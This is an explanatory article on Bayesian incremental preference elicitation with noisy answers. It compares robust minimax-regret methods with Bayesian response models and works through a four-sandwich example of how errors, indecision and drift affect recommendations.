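# Bayesian incremental preference elicitation with noisy answers

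## What is incremental preference elicitation, and why do wrong answers matter?

Incremental preference elicitation is a method for finding out what a person (the decision maker) wants by asking one question at a time and using each answer to choose the next. A question, or query, is usually a comparison between two options. The aim is to recommend the best option for the decision maker, or one nearly as good. Researchers in operations research, decision analysis and artificial intelligence have worked on such procedures since the 1980s, for choices including flights, rental cars, houses and medical treatments.

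Many of these procedures treat every answer as true. When the decision maker says that she prefers one option to another, the procedure permanently discards every description of her preferences that disagrees with that answer. This is efficient but fragile, because people misread questions, lose concentration and change their minds. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over what the decision maker might want and revises it after each answer without discarding any possibility, so later answers can correct for a mistake.

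### Options, criteria and weights

Each option has a list of scores, one for each criterion. The criteria can be qualities of a product, but they can also represent the aims of several people or how an option would turn out under several scenarios (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020, *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*). *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (Adam and Destercke, 2021) uses an everyday example of four sandwiches, scored from 0 to 10 on each criterion, where a high score for price means a cheap sandwich.

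| Sandwich | Flavour | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 |

Some comparisons require no knowledge of the decision maker. If the shop also sold an egg sandwich with 6 for flavour and 6 for price, nobody who cares only about flavour and price should buy it, since ham is better on both. Ham would Pareto-dominate egg, which means that it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. None of the four sandwiches in the table is dominated by another, so all four are Pareto-optimal. Duck has the most flavour and the worst price, cheese has the least flavour and the best price, and ham and fish lie in between. The scores alone don't determine which is best, because that depends on how much flavour the decision maker would give up for a lower price.

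An aggregation function expresses this trade-off as a formula that turns an option's scores into one overall utility, using adjustable weights that represent the decision maker's preferences. The simplest is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results, with weights that add up to 1. For someone who puts a weight of 0.9 on flavour and 0.1 on price, duck has a utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and fish has a utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, so she should choose duck.

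The ordered weighted average sorts an option's scores from lowest to highest and then applies the weights by position in that order, regardless of which criterion each score comes from. With 0.7 on the lowest score and 0.3 on the highest, fish gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 and duck gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. Now fish beats duck, because these weights penalise any sandwich with a serious weakness, such as duck's price. A more general formula, the Choquet integral, gives a weight to every subset of the criteria, so it can represent criteria that reinforce or duplicate each other. It includes the other two formulas as special cases.

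With two criteria the weighted sum has only one unknown, the weight t on flavour, since price must get 1 − t. The four utilities are then straight lines in t:

- cheese: 9 − 4t
- duck: 10t
- fish: 4 + 4t
- ham: 7

Cheese is best when t is below 0.5, ham between 0.5 and 0.7, and duck above 0.7. Fish is never best. It comes closest at t = 0.7, where it is 0.2 behind both ham and duck. (So an option can be Pareto-optimal and still lose under every possible weighting.)

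### Why not ask for the weights directly?

If we knew t, we could work out the recommendation with arithmetic, but few decision makers could tell us t if we asked. Someone choosing a sandwich doesn't know that flavour has a weight of 0.9, for example, and Adam and Destercke remark that it makes little sense to ask. People are much better at comparing two concrete options.

The number of weights also grows quickly with the number of criteria. A Choquet integral over 10 criteria has 1,022 subsets whose weights must be determined. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) tested their methods on a car-rental problem with 150 unknown utility parameters. They doubt that users have the ability or the patience to supply full information of this kind.

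Most of it would be wasted anyway. In the sandwich shop, we only need to know which of three intervals contains t, and finding out takes at most two comparisons. Comparing ham with duck shows whether t is above or below 0.7, and comparing ham with cheese does the same for 0.5. Boutilier and colleagues argue more generally that preferences among unavailable options do not bear directly on the choice, nor do fine distinctions among options already provably worse than others. They add that at some point the gain from a better recommendation is too small to justify another question. Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017), in *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*, agree that determining a Choquet integral completely would take a prohibitive number of queries and is generally unnecessary for a decision.

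Hence the incremental approach, which mixes the questioning with the search for a good option. The procedure starts from everything the weights might be. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Find the option to recommend on present information, and measure how bad that recommendation could still be.
2. If the possible loss is small enough, stop and recommend the option.
3. Otherwise choose a query and put it to the decision maker.
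4. Use the answer to update the information about the weights, and go back to the first step.

Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, trace incremental preference elicitation back to work by White and colleagues in 1984. That work led to a method called ISMAUT, which turned each answer into a constraint on the possible utility functions and often continued until one option was provably the best. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, argued that nobody had studied in depth how to generate good questions, and that the method had no way to choose among the remaining options if the questions ended early. They used regret to address both problems.

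### The robust approach

Regret is the utility a decision maker loses by taking one option when another would have been better. If t is 0.9, someone who takes ham (7) when duck (9) was available has a regret of 2. Before any questions are asked, t is unknown, so the regret is too, but its largest possible value is easy to calculate. The robust approach uses this maximum. It treats every answer as certainly true and guards against the worst case among the weights consistent with those answers.

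Write f_w(x) for the utility of option x under weights w, and W for the set of weights that agree with all the answers so far. Three definitions build on each other:

- The pairwise maximum regret of x against y is the largest value of f_w(y) − f_w(x) over all w in W.
- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise maximum regret against any rival y.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves, and the option that achieves it is the recommendation.

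The definitions are easier to remember with an imaginary opponent. After the procedure recommends x, the opponent picks the weights and the rival that make x look as bad as possible, within the limits the answers allow.

Before the first question t can be anything from 0 to 1. Because the utilities are straight lines, each worst case sits at one end of that range. Adam and Destercke calculate the following values:

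| Recommended | Against cheese | Against duck | Against fish | Against ham | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Duck | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Fish | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ham | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The entry for duck against cheese is 9 because, if the decision maker cares only about price (t = 0), duck is worth 0 to her and cheese 9. Ham has the smallest maximum regret, 3, so it is the first recommendation. Ham's regret reaches 3 if she cares only about flavour, since duck is then worth 10 to her and ham 7.

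Ham's worst case also determines the first query. In a method called the current solution strategy, the procedure asks the decision maker to compare the current recommendation with the alternative that beats it by the most in that worst case, here ham with duck. If she says duck, then 10t must be at least 7, so the procedure rules out all values of t below 0.7. For the remaining values, duck is at least as good as every other sandwich, so its maximum regret is 0 and the procedure recommends it after one question.

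Larger problems work the same way in more dimensions. For a weighted sum, the answer "x rather than y" is a linear inequality in the weights, which cuts the set of remaining weights along a flat surface and keeps one side. Linear programming then finds each pairwise maximum regret exactly.

### What the approach guarantees when every answer is right

If the aggregation function is the right one and the decision maker never errs, her true weights stay inside W, and the loss from following the recommendation cannot exceed the current minimax regret. This holds after every question, so she can stop at any time and know the most she might be losing.

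The bound also cannot get worse, because each answer shrinks W, and the maximum over a subset cannot be larger than the maximum over the full set. Wang and Boutilier note this in a footnote, and Adam and Destercke prove it. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on a regret-based search algorithm, notes that if the minimax regret reaches 0, the recommended option is certain to be the one the decision maker prefers. In practice the procedure usually stops earlier, once the regret is below a tolerance fixed in advance. The decision maker can then lose at most that tolerance.

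A bound that never rises might still stop falling before it reaches 0. Wang and Boutilier rule this out for one type of query, the standard gamble, in which the decision maker chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. They prove that as long as the minimax regret is above 0, some query has a positive expected improvement. Their favoured strategy is to ask the query with the largest expected improvement, and at least one of its two possible answers lowers the regret. No theorem is necessary for simple comparisons on a short list, because four sandwiches make only six pairs and a truthful answer settles a pair permanently.

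Boutilier and colleagues also prove how quickly regret falls, though for a cruder strategy than the current solution strategy. Suppose the utility function has n unknown parameters, each within a known interval, and let m be an upper limit on the initial regret, calculated from the widths of the intervals. Each query asks whether the parameter with the widest interval lies above that interval's midpoint, so each answer halves the interval. After n × log₂(m/ε) queries, the minimax regret is at most ε. With 10 parameters and an initial limit of 1, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 takes seven rounds of halving, or 70 queries.

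The current solution strategy has no such theorem behind it, but it did much better than the halving strategy in their simulations. On the car-rental problem, a version that asks about single parameters cut the average minimax regret from 18% of the best attainable utility to under 2% in 80 questions. The halving strategy did poorly because it spent many of its questions on kinds of car that nobody could rent.

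When the answers are right, the guarantee also tends to overstate the loss. Wang and Boutilier simulated a bidding problem with 27 possible decisions. The average loss was under 10% after 5 queries, but the guaranteed loss took about 20 to reach that level. Benabbou and colleagues found a similar gap with 1,000 options and 10 criteria. The real loss was below a tenth of the initial minimax regret after about 8 queries, while the guaranteed loss took about 20. A decision maker who stops early is therefore usually better off than the bound suggests, though the simulated decision makers in these experiments answered every query correctly.

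### What one wrong answer does

In the sandwich shop example, a decision maker whose t is 0.9 values duck at 9, fish at 7.6, ham at 7 and cheese at 5.4. The procedure asks whether she prefers ham or duck, and she says "ham", perhaps because she was distracted or misread the menu.

The robust approach restricts t to at most 0.7 and discards the rest, including the true value. Duck can now tie with ham at exactly 0.7 but can never beat it. Over the range from 0 to 0.7, ham could still lose 2 to cheese, but cheese could lose at most 0.8 to any alternative, so the procedure switches its recommendation to cheese, which is the worst of the four for this person. Ham and duck are equally strong rivals to cheese, so suppose the next query is cheese against ham. She correctly answers ham this time, which puts t between 0.5 and 0.7. Nothing beats ham over that range, so the minimax regret is 0 and the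 questions end.

| Stage | Remaining range of t | Recommendation | Guaranteed maximum loss | Real loss at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0 to 1 | Ham | 3 | 2 |
| After the wrong answer | 0 to 0.7 | Cheese | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| After the next, correct answer | 0.5 to 0.7 | Ham | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns show that the wrong answer lowered the guaranteed loss from 3 to 0.8 while raising the real loss from 2 to 3.6. The procedure ends by certifying ham as the perfect choice for someone who would have been 2 points happier with duck. Choosing duck as the second rival would not have helped, because she would have correctly answered "duck" and the procedure would still have ended with ham and a regret of 0. A correct answer to the first query would have got her the duck sandwich immediately.

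Adam and Destercke make the same point with a decision maker who also has t = 0.9 but makes a different mistake, claiming to prefer fish to duck. This answer limits t to at most two thirds, and no later answer can restore the true value.

Under the current solution strategy, the procedure cannot detect a wrong answer. Boutilier and colleagues show that as long as the minimax regret is above 0, the recommendation is better under some of the remaining weights and its rival is better under others. Either answer is therefore consistent with everything the decision maker has said before, and she can never contradict herself. They regard this as an advantage because no question is redundant, but it is only an advantage for people who make no mistakes. Other ways of choosing questions can reveal a contradiction, but the robust approach offers no good way to use it. If the next query had been fish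 against ham, our decision maker would have correctly answered "fish", which requires t to be at least 0.75. Her earlier answer limited t to at most 0.7, so no possible value of t would remain, and there would be no basis for a recommendation.

The same breakdown can occur when the decision maker makes no mistakes but the formula is wrong. Suppose she values an option mainly for its strongest point, using an ordered weighted average with weight 0.1 on the lowest score and 0.9 on the highest. Duck is then worth 9 to her, cheese 8.6, fish 7.6 and ham 7, so she truthfully says that she prefers duck to cheese and cheese to ham. Under a weighted sum, the first answer holds only if t is at least 0.64 and the second only if t is at most 0.5, so no value of t fits both. Adam and Destercke note that the robust guarantee assumes that the decision maker never errs and that the family of aggregation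 functions is the right one. They consider both assumptions unrealistic in many applications.

The researchers who built the robust approach knew about the first problem. Wang and Boutilier left noisy and inconsistent answers to future work. Boutilier and colleagues did the same three years later, and added that methods like theirs would need to withstand the errors people typically make in order to be widely used.

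### How the Bayesian alternative arose

In 2000 Chajewska, Koller and Parr had already proposed an alternative. Their procedure starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the decision maker's possible utilities, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each answer. Their queries involved gambles, which a later variant replaced with simpler questions about outcomes that are certain. Bourdache and colleagues describe this line of work as an exception, because almost every other procedure worked by shrinking the set of possible weights. They say it better tolerates errors and answers that are inconsistent over time.

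Boutilier and colleagues had considered a Bayesian approach but decided against it, partly because a sensible prior over the preferences of a wide range of people is hard to obtain and the updating needs computational approximations. They also objected that a recommendation can be nearly optimal on average but far from optimal for a particular person. They report that procurement clients had complained about this because they wanted a firm limit on the savings they might miss, even if they were unlikely to miss any.

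This objection is fair as long as the answers are right. But the firm limit covers only weights still in the set, and one wrong answer may have removed the buyer's true weights. The sandwich eater had a firm limit of 0 and lost 2. When errors are likely, the choice is between a guarantee whose premise is probably false and an average that accounts for the errors. That average is only as good as the prior and the response model, which assigns an assumed probability to each answer given the true weights.

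Bourdache and colleagues keep the loop and the current solution strategy, but replace each maximum regret between two options with an average over the current distribution. In the sandwich shop, the mistaken "ham" would then make a t of 0.9 less probable without ruling it out, and if she later chose fish over ham, 0.9 would become more probable again.

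## How can wrong and inconsistent answers be modelled?

A Bayesian procedure can only make allowance for mistakes if it has some idea of how likely they are. The response model supplies this. Most response models begin with the utility gap between the two options in the query:

d = f_w(x) − f_w(y)

The right answer for someone with weights w is x if d is positive and y if d is negative. The models differ in how the risk of a wrong answer changes with the size of d.

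The sandwich eater with a weight of 0.9 on flavour can easily choose between duck and cheese, which score 9 and 5.4, a gap of 3.6. Fish and ham are nearly tied at 7.6 and 7, a gap of 0.6.

### Constant, probit and logistic errors

The constant-error model gives the right answer the same probability δ for every pair:

P(x) = δ if d > 0, and 1 − δ if d < 0

The constant-error model assumes that the user answers every question correctly with the same probability δ, however easy the question is. With δ = 0.9, she gets one question in ten wrong on average. In *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier list this model among the commonly used response models, along with error-free answers (δ = 1) and the logistic model.

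Probit and logistic models come from random utility theory, which economists use to explain why the same person chooses differently on different occasions. In this theory, a random error distorts the utility of each option on each occasion, and the person picks whichever option then seems better. Errors of a given size are more likely to reverse the choice when the options are close in utility.

The probit model assumes a Gaussian error. Bourdache and colleagues add a single error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to the utility gap, and the decision maker answers x if the total is positive. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

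P(x) = Φ(d/σ)

The logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that each option has its own error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale s. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, derive the formula in full:

1. The decision maker chooses x if the error on y is no larger than the error on x plus d.
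2. If the error on x is e, this has probability exp(−exp(−(e + d)/s)), from the Gumbel distribution function.
3. To average over e, substitute v = exp(−e/s). The average becomes the integral of exp(−v(1 + exp(−d/s))) for v from 0 to infinity.
4. That integral is 1/(1 + exp(−d/s)).

So P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/s)). Many authors write β for 1/s, so a high β means a reliable decision maker.

To compare the models fairly, suppose each one gives her a 10% chance of error on ham against duck, where the gap is 2. This requires δ = 0.9, σ = 1.56 and s = 0.91. Her chances of a wrong answer are then:

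| Query | Gap | Constant | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish or ham | 0.6 | 10% | 35% | 34% |
| Ham or duck | 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Duck or cheese | 3.6 | 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% |

Under the constant model, an answer about a near-tie is as reliable as any other, which is implausible if people make errors because the options are hard to tell apart. Under the other two models, most errors occur on close pairs, where they also do the least harm.

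The probit and logistic models hardly differ in the table, but they diverge for extreme gaps. For someone who cares only about price, cheese beats duck by 9. The probability that she answers "duck" is about 1 in 20,000 under the logistic model and about 1 in 250 million under the probit model. If she pressed the wrong button, a procedure using the probit model would almost rule out her true weights, much as the robust approach does.

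A mixture model guards against this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods for training AI systems on people's judgements, describes one that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. It assumes that a person follows the logistic model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. No answer then has a probability below 5%, so a single mistake can't distort the estimated preferences much.

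The error rate depends on the questions as well as the person, except under the constant model. Bourdache and colleagues scaled utilities to between 0 and 1 and simulated answers with σ = 0.01. Even this small σ made 16% of the answers wrong in one type of problem and 14% in another. Doubling σ raised these rates to 24% and 21%. The current solution strategy often asks about close pairs, which makes errors more likely.

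### Setting the amount of noise

The logistic formula depends on the gap d and the noise s only through their ratio d/s. Multiplying every utility and s by ten would leave the probability of each answer unchanged. Someone with strong preferences and large errors is therefore indistinguishable from someone with weak preferences and small errors, however many questions they answer.

Normalisation removes the ambiguity. In the sandwich shop the weights add up to 1 and the scores run from 0 to 10, so s is measured in points on that scale. We could equally well fix s at 1 and let the weights add up to anything. Our decision maker's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would then become 0.99 and 0.11, and their total of 1.1 would measure her reliability. Chen and Liu fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1, then estimate the utility function and s together from choices between lotteries.

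*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the noise level cannot be identified without a calibration task, in which the utilities are known in advance. Such a task fixes the utilities by telling people what to aim for, whereas normalisation solves the same problem by fixing them by convention.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested calibration for robots that learn from human feedback. They asked for 20 pieces of feedback on tasks with known goals and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. When simulated people were very unreliable, the fitted β gave much better results than the usual default of β = 1, and nearly the same results as the true β.

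Without calibration, a procedure can learn the noise alongside the weights, but this is risky early on. After a few answers, some weights usually agree with all of them. The likelihood is then highest as s approaches 0, so a maximum-likelihood estimate would imply that the decision maker never errs. Chen and Liu prevent this by setting a minimum for s. A Bayesian procedure can instead give s a prior, which keeps some probability on larger values.

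Underestimating the noise has different consequences from overestimating it. Suppose our decision maker mistakenly says that she prefers ham to duck, which has a probability of 10% if s is 0.91. A procedure that assumes s = 0.25 gives this answer a probability of 0.03% at her true weights, so one mistake nearly eliminates those weights. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, the likelihood of the truth after a wrong answer falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

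If the procedure assumes s = 4 instead, the mistake has a probability of 38% and does little harm, but correct answers also provide less information. With s = 0.91, the answer "duck" is nine times as likely if t is 0.9 as if t is 0.5. With s = 4, it is only 1.65 times as likely, so it takes five such answers to provide the same evidence.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that when in doubt, it is better to underestimate people's reliability. Their experiments support this for a fixed number of questions. If questions continue until a confidence threshold is reached, underestimating reliability would make the interview longer.

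### When the options are too alike or too different

So far the noise has been the same for every pair, but some researchers let it depend on how far apart the options are. They mostly use an ideal-point model, which places the options and the decision maker in the same space and assumes she prefers the nearer option. The utility gap is the squared distance from her to y minus the squared distance from her to x. The logistic formula multiplies this gap by a noise constant k, which corresponds to 1/s.

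*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) lists four existing settings and proposes a fifth. The table shows the chance of error for a decision maker on the line through both options, 0.5 units from their midpoint. L is the distance between the options, and the constants give a 10% chance of error when L is 1.

| Setting | Noise constant | L = 0.1 | L = 1 | L = 5 |
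|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | k₀ | 45% | 10% | 0.002% |
| Normalised | k₀/(2L) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Normalised probit | as above, with a Gaussian error | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Decaying | k₀ exp(−2L) | 21% | 10% | 50% |
| Confidence-aware | depends on her distance from each option | 35% | 10% | 25% |

With a constant k, answers are most reliable when the options compared are as different as possible. Normalising removes this effect, so only the respondent's distance from the boundary between "nearer to x" and "nearer to y" matters. The decaying setting makes very different options almost impossible to compare.

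In the confidence-aware model, the error in judging each option grows with its squared distance from the decision maker. If D_x and D_y are the squared distances, the logistic formula is applied to

(D_y − D_x) / (σ₀ √(D_x² + D_y²))

This ratio is largest when one option is exactly what she wants. It is small when the options are nearly identical or when both are far from her in opposite directions. Nadagouda and colleagues present the model as a way to capture both kinds of difficulty, but the decaying setting also captures them. In that setting, the answers of a decision maker at a fixed distance from the boundary are most reliable when L is 0.5 and less reliable when L is smaller or larger. The difference is that the decaying setting uses a fixed scale for what counts as too far, whereas the confidence-aware model measures distance relative to her own position.

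It is unclear which setting describes people best. Nadagouda and colleagues offer their model as an intuition about how people choose, and their experiments compare ways of selecting questions, not response models. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) defines the constant, normalised and decaying settings and tests what happens when the procedure assumes the wrong kind of error. In one simulation, the answers had normalised Gaussian errors while the procedure assumed decaying logistic ones. Accuracy fell for all the methods compared, but their ranking by accuracy stayed broadly the same.

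### Answers of "no preference"

A decision maker who can't choose between fish and ham might prefer to say so. The simplest way to allow this is to set a threshold ε. She chooses x if d is above ε, y if d is below −ε, and otherwise reports no preference. *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010) uses this rule because it makes updating fast.

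They simulated their users with a different model, to see whether the procedure could cope with the mismatch. A simulated user reports no preference with probability exp(−|d|), and otherwise answers according to the logistic model with s = 1. For our sandwich eater, this would give the following probabilities:

| Query | Right answer | Wrong answer | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish or ham | 29% | 16% | 55% |
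| Duck or cheese | 94.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The procedure's best method of choosing questions still reduced the average loss with every query. However, this was a mild test of its tolerance for mistakes, because Guo and Sanner drew each attribute's utility from a range of 1 to 100, and with a utility gap of just 10 their users would err about once in 22,000 answers.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for having no preference. A person is indifferent when little is at stake, and conflicted when strong considerations pull in opposite directions. They add up two quantities over the criteria:

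- r, the total evidence, is the sum of each weight times the absolute difference in scores.
- κ, the net evidence, is the same sum with the signs kept, so that opposing considerations cancel.

A person is indifferent between two options if r is below a threshold, and conflicted if r is above it but κ is small relative to r. For someone with t = 0.6, cheese beats duck and ham beats fish, both by 0.6, so the probit and logistic models treat the two questions the same. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, r is 0.18 for ham and fish but 0.66 for cheese and duck, where a large difference in flavour offsets a large difference in price. At the thresholds of 0.25 that Flanigan and Si use in one experiment, this person is indifferent between ham and fish and conflicted between cheese and duck.

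That experiment examined what happens when undecided people have to choose. Simulated people judged who should receive a scarce resource, and the learner assumed ordinary logistic errors. When undecided, some of the simulated people tossed a coin, some followed their most important criterion, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves.

| How undecided people chose | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
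|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important criterion | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret, measured as a share of the available range of utility, was small, but the estimated weights were quite inaccurate. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the estimates shifted towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs. Answers chosen by coin toss caused no such systematic shift.

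Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. With thresholds of 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 queries was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers that followed the logistic model perfectly. Discarding the undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34, because the remaining answers are not a random sample. The learner did almost as well when it also had to estimate the thresholds, and separating conflict from indifference barely helped. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people report indecision accurately, while real people might use "no preference" to avoid the effort of deciding.

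### Are errors independent?

Nearly all of these models assume that errors are independent, so once the weights are known, the error in one answer gives no information about the error in another. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) states this assumption formally and extends it to repeated answers to the same query, treating each as a new draw from the same distribution. The assumption is convenient because it makes the probability of a series of answers the product of their separate probabilities.

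It also makes repeating a question seem like a reliable way to correct errors. If she has a 10% chance of error when comparing ham with duck, taking the majority of three answers reduces it to 2.8%, and the majority of five reduces it to 0.9%. Repetition helps less with close pairs. For fish against ham, asking three times reduces the error only from 34% to 27%. Canal and colleagues describe an earlier method that repeats every query and takes a majority vote, and note that it is meant for errors that do not persist.

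Suppose instead that she has misread the menu and thinks ham is much tastier than it is. She will say "ham" every time. Under the independent logistic model with s = 0.91, three such answers favour t = 0.5 over t = 0.9 by 729 to 1. The ratio should have stayed at 9 to 1 after the first answer, because the second and third add no information, so the procedure becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. Rephrasing the question would not help, and the same misreading would distort her comparisons of ham with fish and cheese.

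A response model could make errors persist by drawing one error for each option and keeping it for the whole interview. Random utility theory already gives each option its own error, but draws a new one for every question, which makes errors independent across questions. If errors persisted, repeated answers would provide little new information, which would favour asking about other options.

Persistent errors are also hard to measure. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat the same risky choice about 75–85% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, this implies an error rate of roughly 8–15%. But a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent, so the true rate could be higher.

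### Other sources of inconsistency

A response model can represent both slips of attention and indecision. Slips depend little on the utility gap, so they can be modelled with a constant error rate or a mixture with random answers. Indecision arises mostly when options are close or conflicting. The probit and logistic models capture this in part, and the "no preference" models capture it more fully.

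Drift is different because the weights themselves change. Viappiani and Boutilier note that people often construct their preferences while making a decision. Suppose our sandwich eater starts with t = 0.9 and, after thinking about her budget, ends with t = 0.4. All her answers may be right when she gives them, but a standard response model assumes a single set of weights and has to treat some of the answers as errors. If the procedure estimates t at the midpoint, 0.65, it will recommend ham, although her favourite was duck at the start and cheese at the end. A model of drift must let the weights vary. Chen and Liu describe models in which utility depends on a changing state, but do not include them in their own method.

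A wrong aggregation function can also make truthful answers look inconsistent. In the earlier example, one person judged sandwiches mainly by their strongest point. No weighted sum fits that person's truthful answers, so a response model that assumes a weighted sum has to treat at least one of them as a mistake. Unlike a slip, this apparent mistake will recur whenever the question is repeated. A higher noise level limits the damage by making the procedure less confident, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting the noise improved results even for people with systematic biases. But fitting the noise does not correct the aggregation function, and Adam and Destercke use such contradictions as a warning that the function may be wrong.

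Answers can be misleading even when they don't contradict each other. Flanigan and Si give the example of a person who wants benefits shared equally overall and has a slight preference for her own family. Questions about single cases cannot reveal her concern for equality, because whether a case makes the overall split more equal depends on all the others. Her answers reflect only the slight preference, and a model that leaves out equality fits them perfectly. The resulting recommendation gives everything to her family, which is close to the worst possible outcome by her own standards.

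## How does each answer change the beliefs about the decision maker?

After each answer, a Bayesian procedure multiplies the prior probability of each possible weight vector by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer. It then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The result is the posterior, and the calculation is Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) = p(w) × P(answer | w) / P(answer)

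The response model gives P(answer | w), and the posterior after each answer becomes the prior for the next question. If the errors are independent, the order of the answers does not affect the final posterior.

### Updating in the sandwich shop

Suppose every value of the flavour weight t is equally likely at first. The probability that a sandwich is best is then the length of its interval, which is 0.5 for cheese, 0.2 for ham and 0.3 for duck. The decision maker's true t is again 0.9, and she again mistakenly says she prefers ham to duck. The procedure uses the constant-error model with δ = 0.8.

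"Ham" is the right answer for every t below 0.7, so the procedure multiplies the probabilities of cheese and ham by 0.8 and that of duck by 0.2. The products are 0.40, 0.16 and 0.06, which add up to 0.62. Dividing by this total gives 0.65, 0.26 and 0.10. If she then answers the same question correctly four times, the beliefs change as follows:

| Answer | Cheese | Ham | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
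| "Ham" (wrong) | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| "Duck" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "Duck" | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| "Duck" | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| "Duck" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Each "duck" multiplies the odds that duck is best by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "ham" divides them by 4, so one right answer exactly cancels one wrong one. Under the robust approach, the same mistake ruled out duck for good. (Repeating a question keeps the arithmetic simple, but it only works this well if her errors are independent.)

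A mistaken "ham" followed by a correct "duck" restores the original beliefs under the constant model, but not under the logistic model. With s = 0.91 in the logistic model, the answer "ham" lowers the probability of duck to 0.09, much as before. The answer "duck" then changes the probabilities to 0.10 for cheese, 0.42 for ham and 0.48 for duck. People rarely contradict themselves about options they find very different, so the two answers together suggest that ham and duck are nearly tied for her, which puts t near 0.7.

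### Why more criteria make this harder

With one unknown weight, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to a fine grid of values. Ten criteria have nine free weights, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10¹⁸ points. The posterior is still easy to write down as the prior multiplied by one factor for each answer. But its total, its mean and the average regret of an option are hard to calculate, because each is an integral over all the weights.

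*Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Sauré and Vielma, 2019), a paper on market-research questionnaires, notes that even approximating the mean and covariance this way can take a lot of computation. Practical methods therefore replace the exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute, and what is lost differs from method to method.

### Sampling the hidden utility gap

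One solution comes from Albert and Chib's *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data* (1993), and it relies on the probit model. Let q be the list of differences between the scores of x and y, so that the utility gap is w·q, the sum of each weight times its difference. With the probit model's Gaussian error ε added, the gap becomes z = w·q + ε, and her answer tells us only the sign of z. If we could see z itself, it would be an ordinary noisy measurement of the weights, and the standard formulas of linear regression would turn a Gaussian prior into a Gaussian posterior. The method therefore fills in plausible values of z:

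1. Start from any weight vector w.
2. For each answer so far, draw a z from the Gaussian centred on w·q, keeping only positive values if she chose x and only negative values if she chose y.
3. Treat these z as real measurements, work out the resulting Gaussian distribution of the weights, and draw a new w from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

After a settling-in period, the successive values of w form a sample from the exact posterior, though neighbouring draws resemble each other.

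Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2019), in *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression*, adapted this to handle one answer at a time. Their procedure draws many values of z for the latest answer, computes a Gaussian for each, and averages them into a new estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles or it reaches a maximum number of passes, then carries only the final distribution forward to the next question.

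As printed, their algorithm applies each z to its current estimate, but the equation it is meant to solve applies each z to the prior. From the second pass onwards, the estimate already includes the answer, so each pass counts the answer again and the estimate becomes too certain. This may only be a slip in the notation, but implementations should start each pass from the prior.

The method needs a utility that is linear in the weights, but this allows more than plain weighted sums. An ordered weighted average qualifies if the scores are sorted first, so fish becomes (4, 8), duck becomes (0, 10), and q is (4, −2). A Choquet integral that allows only pairs of criteria to interact can also be rewritten in linear form, but with five criteria it has 25 coefficients. The time between questions was about 5 seconds for the ordered weighted average and 35 seconds for the Choquet integral.

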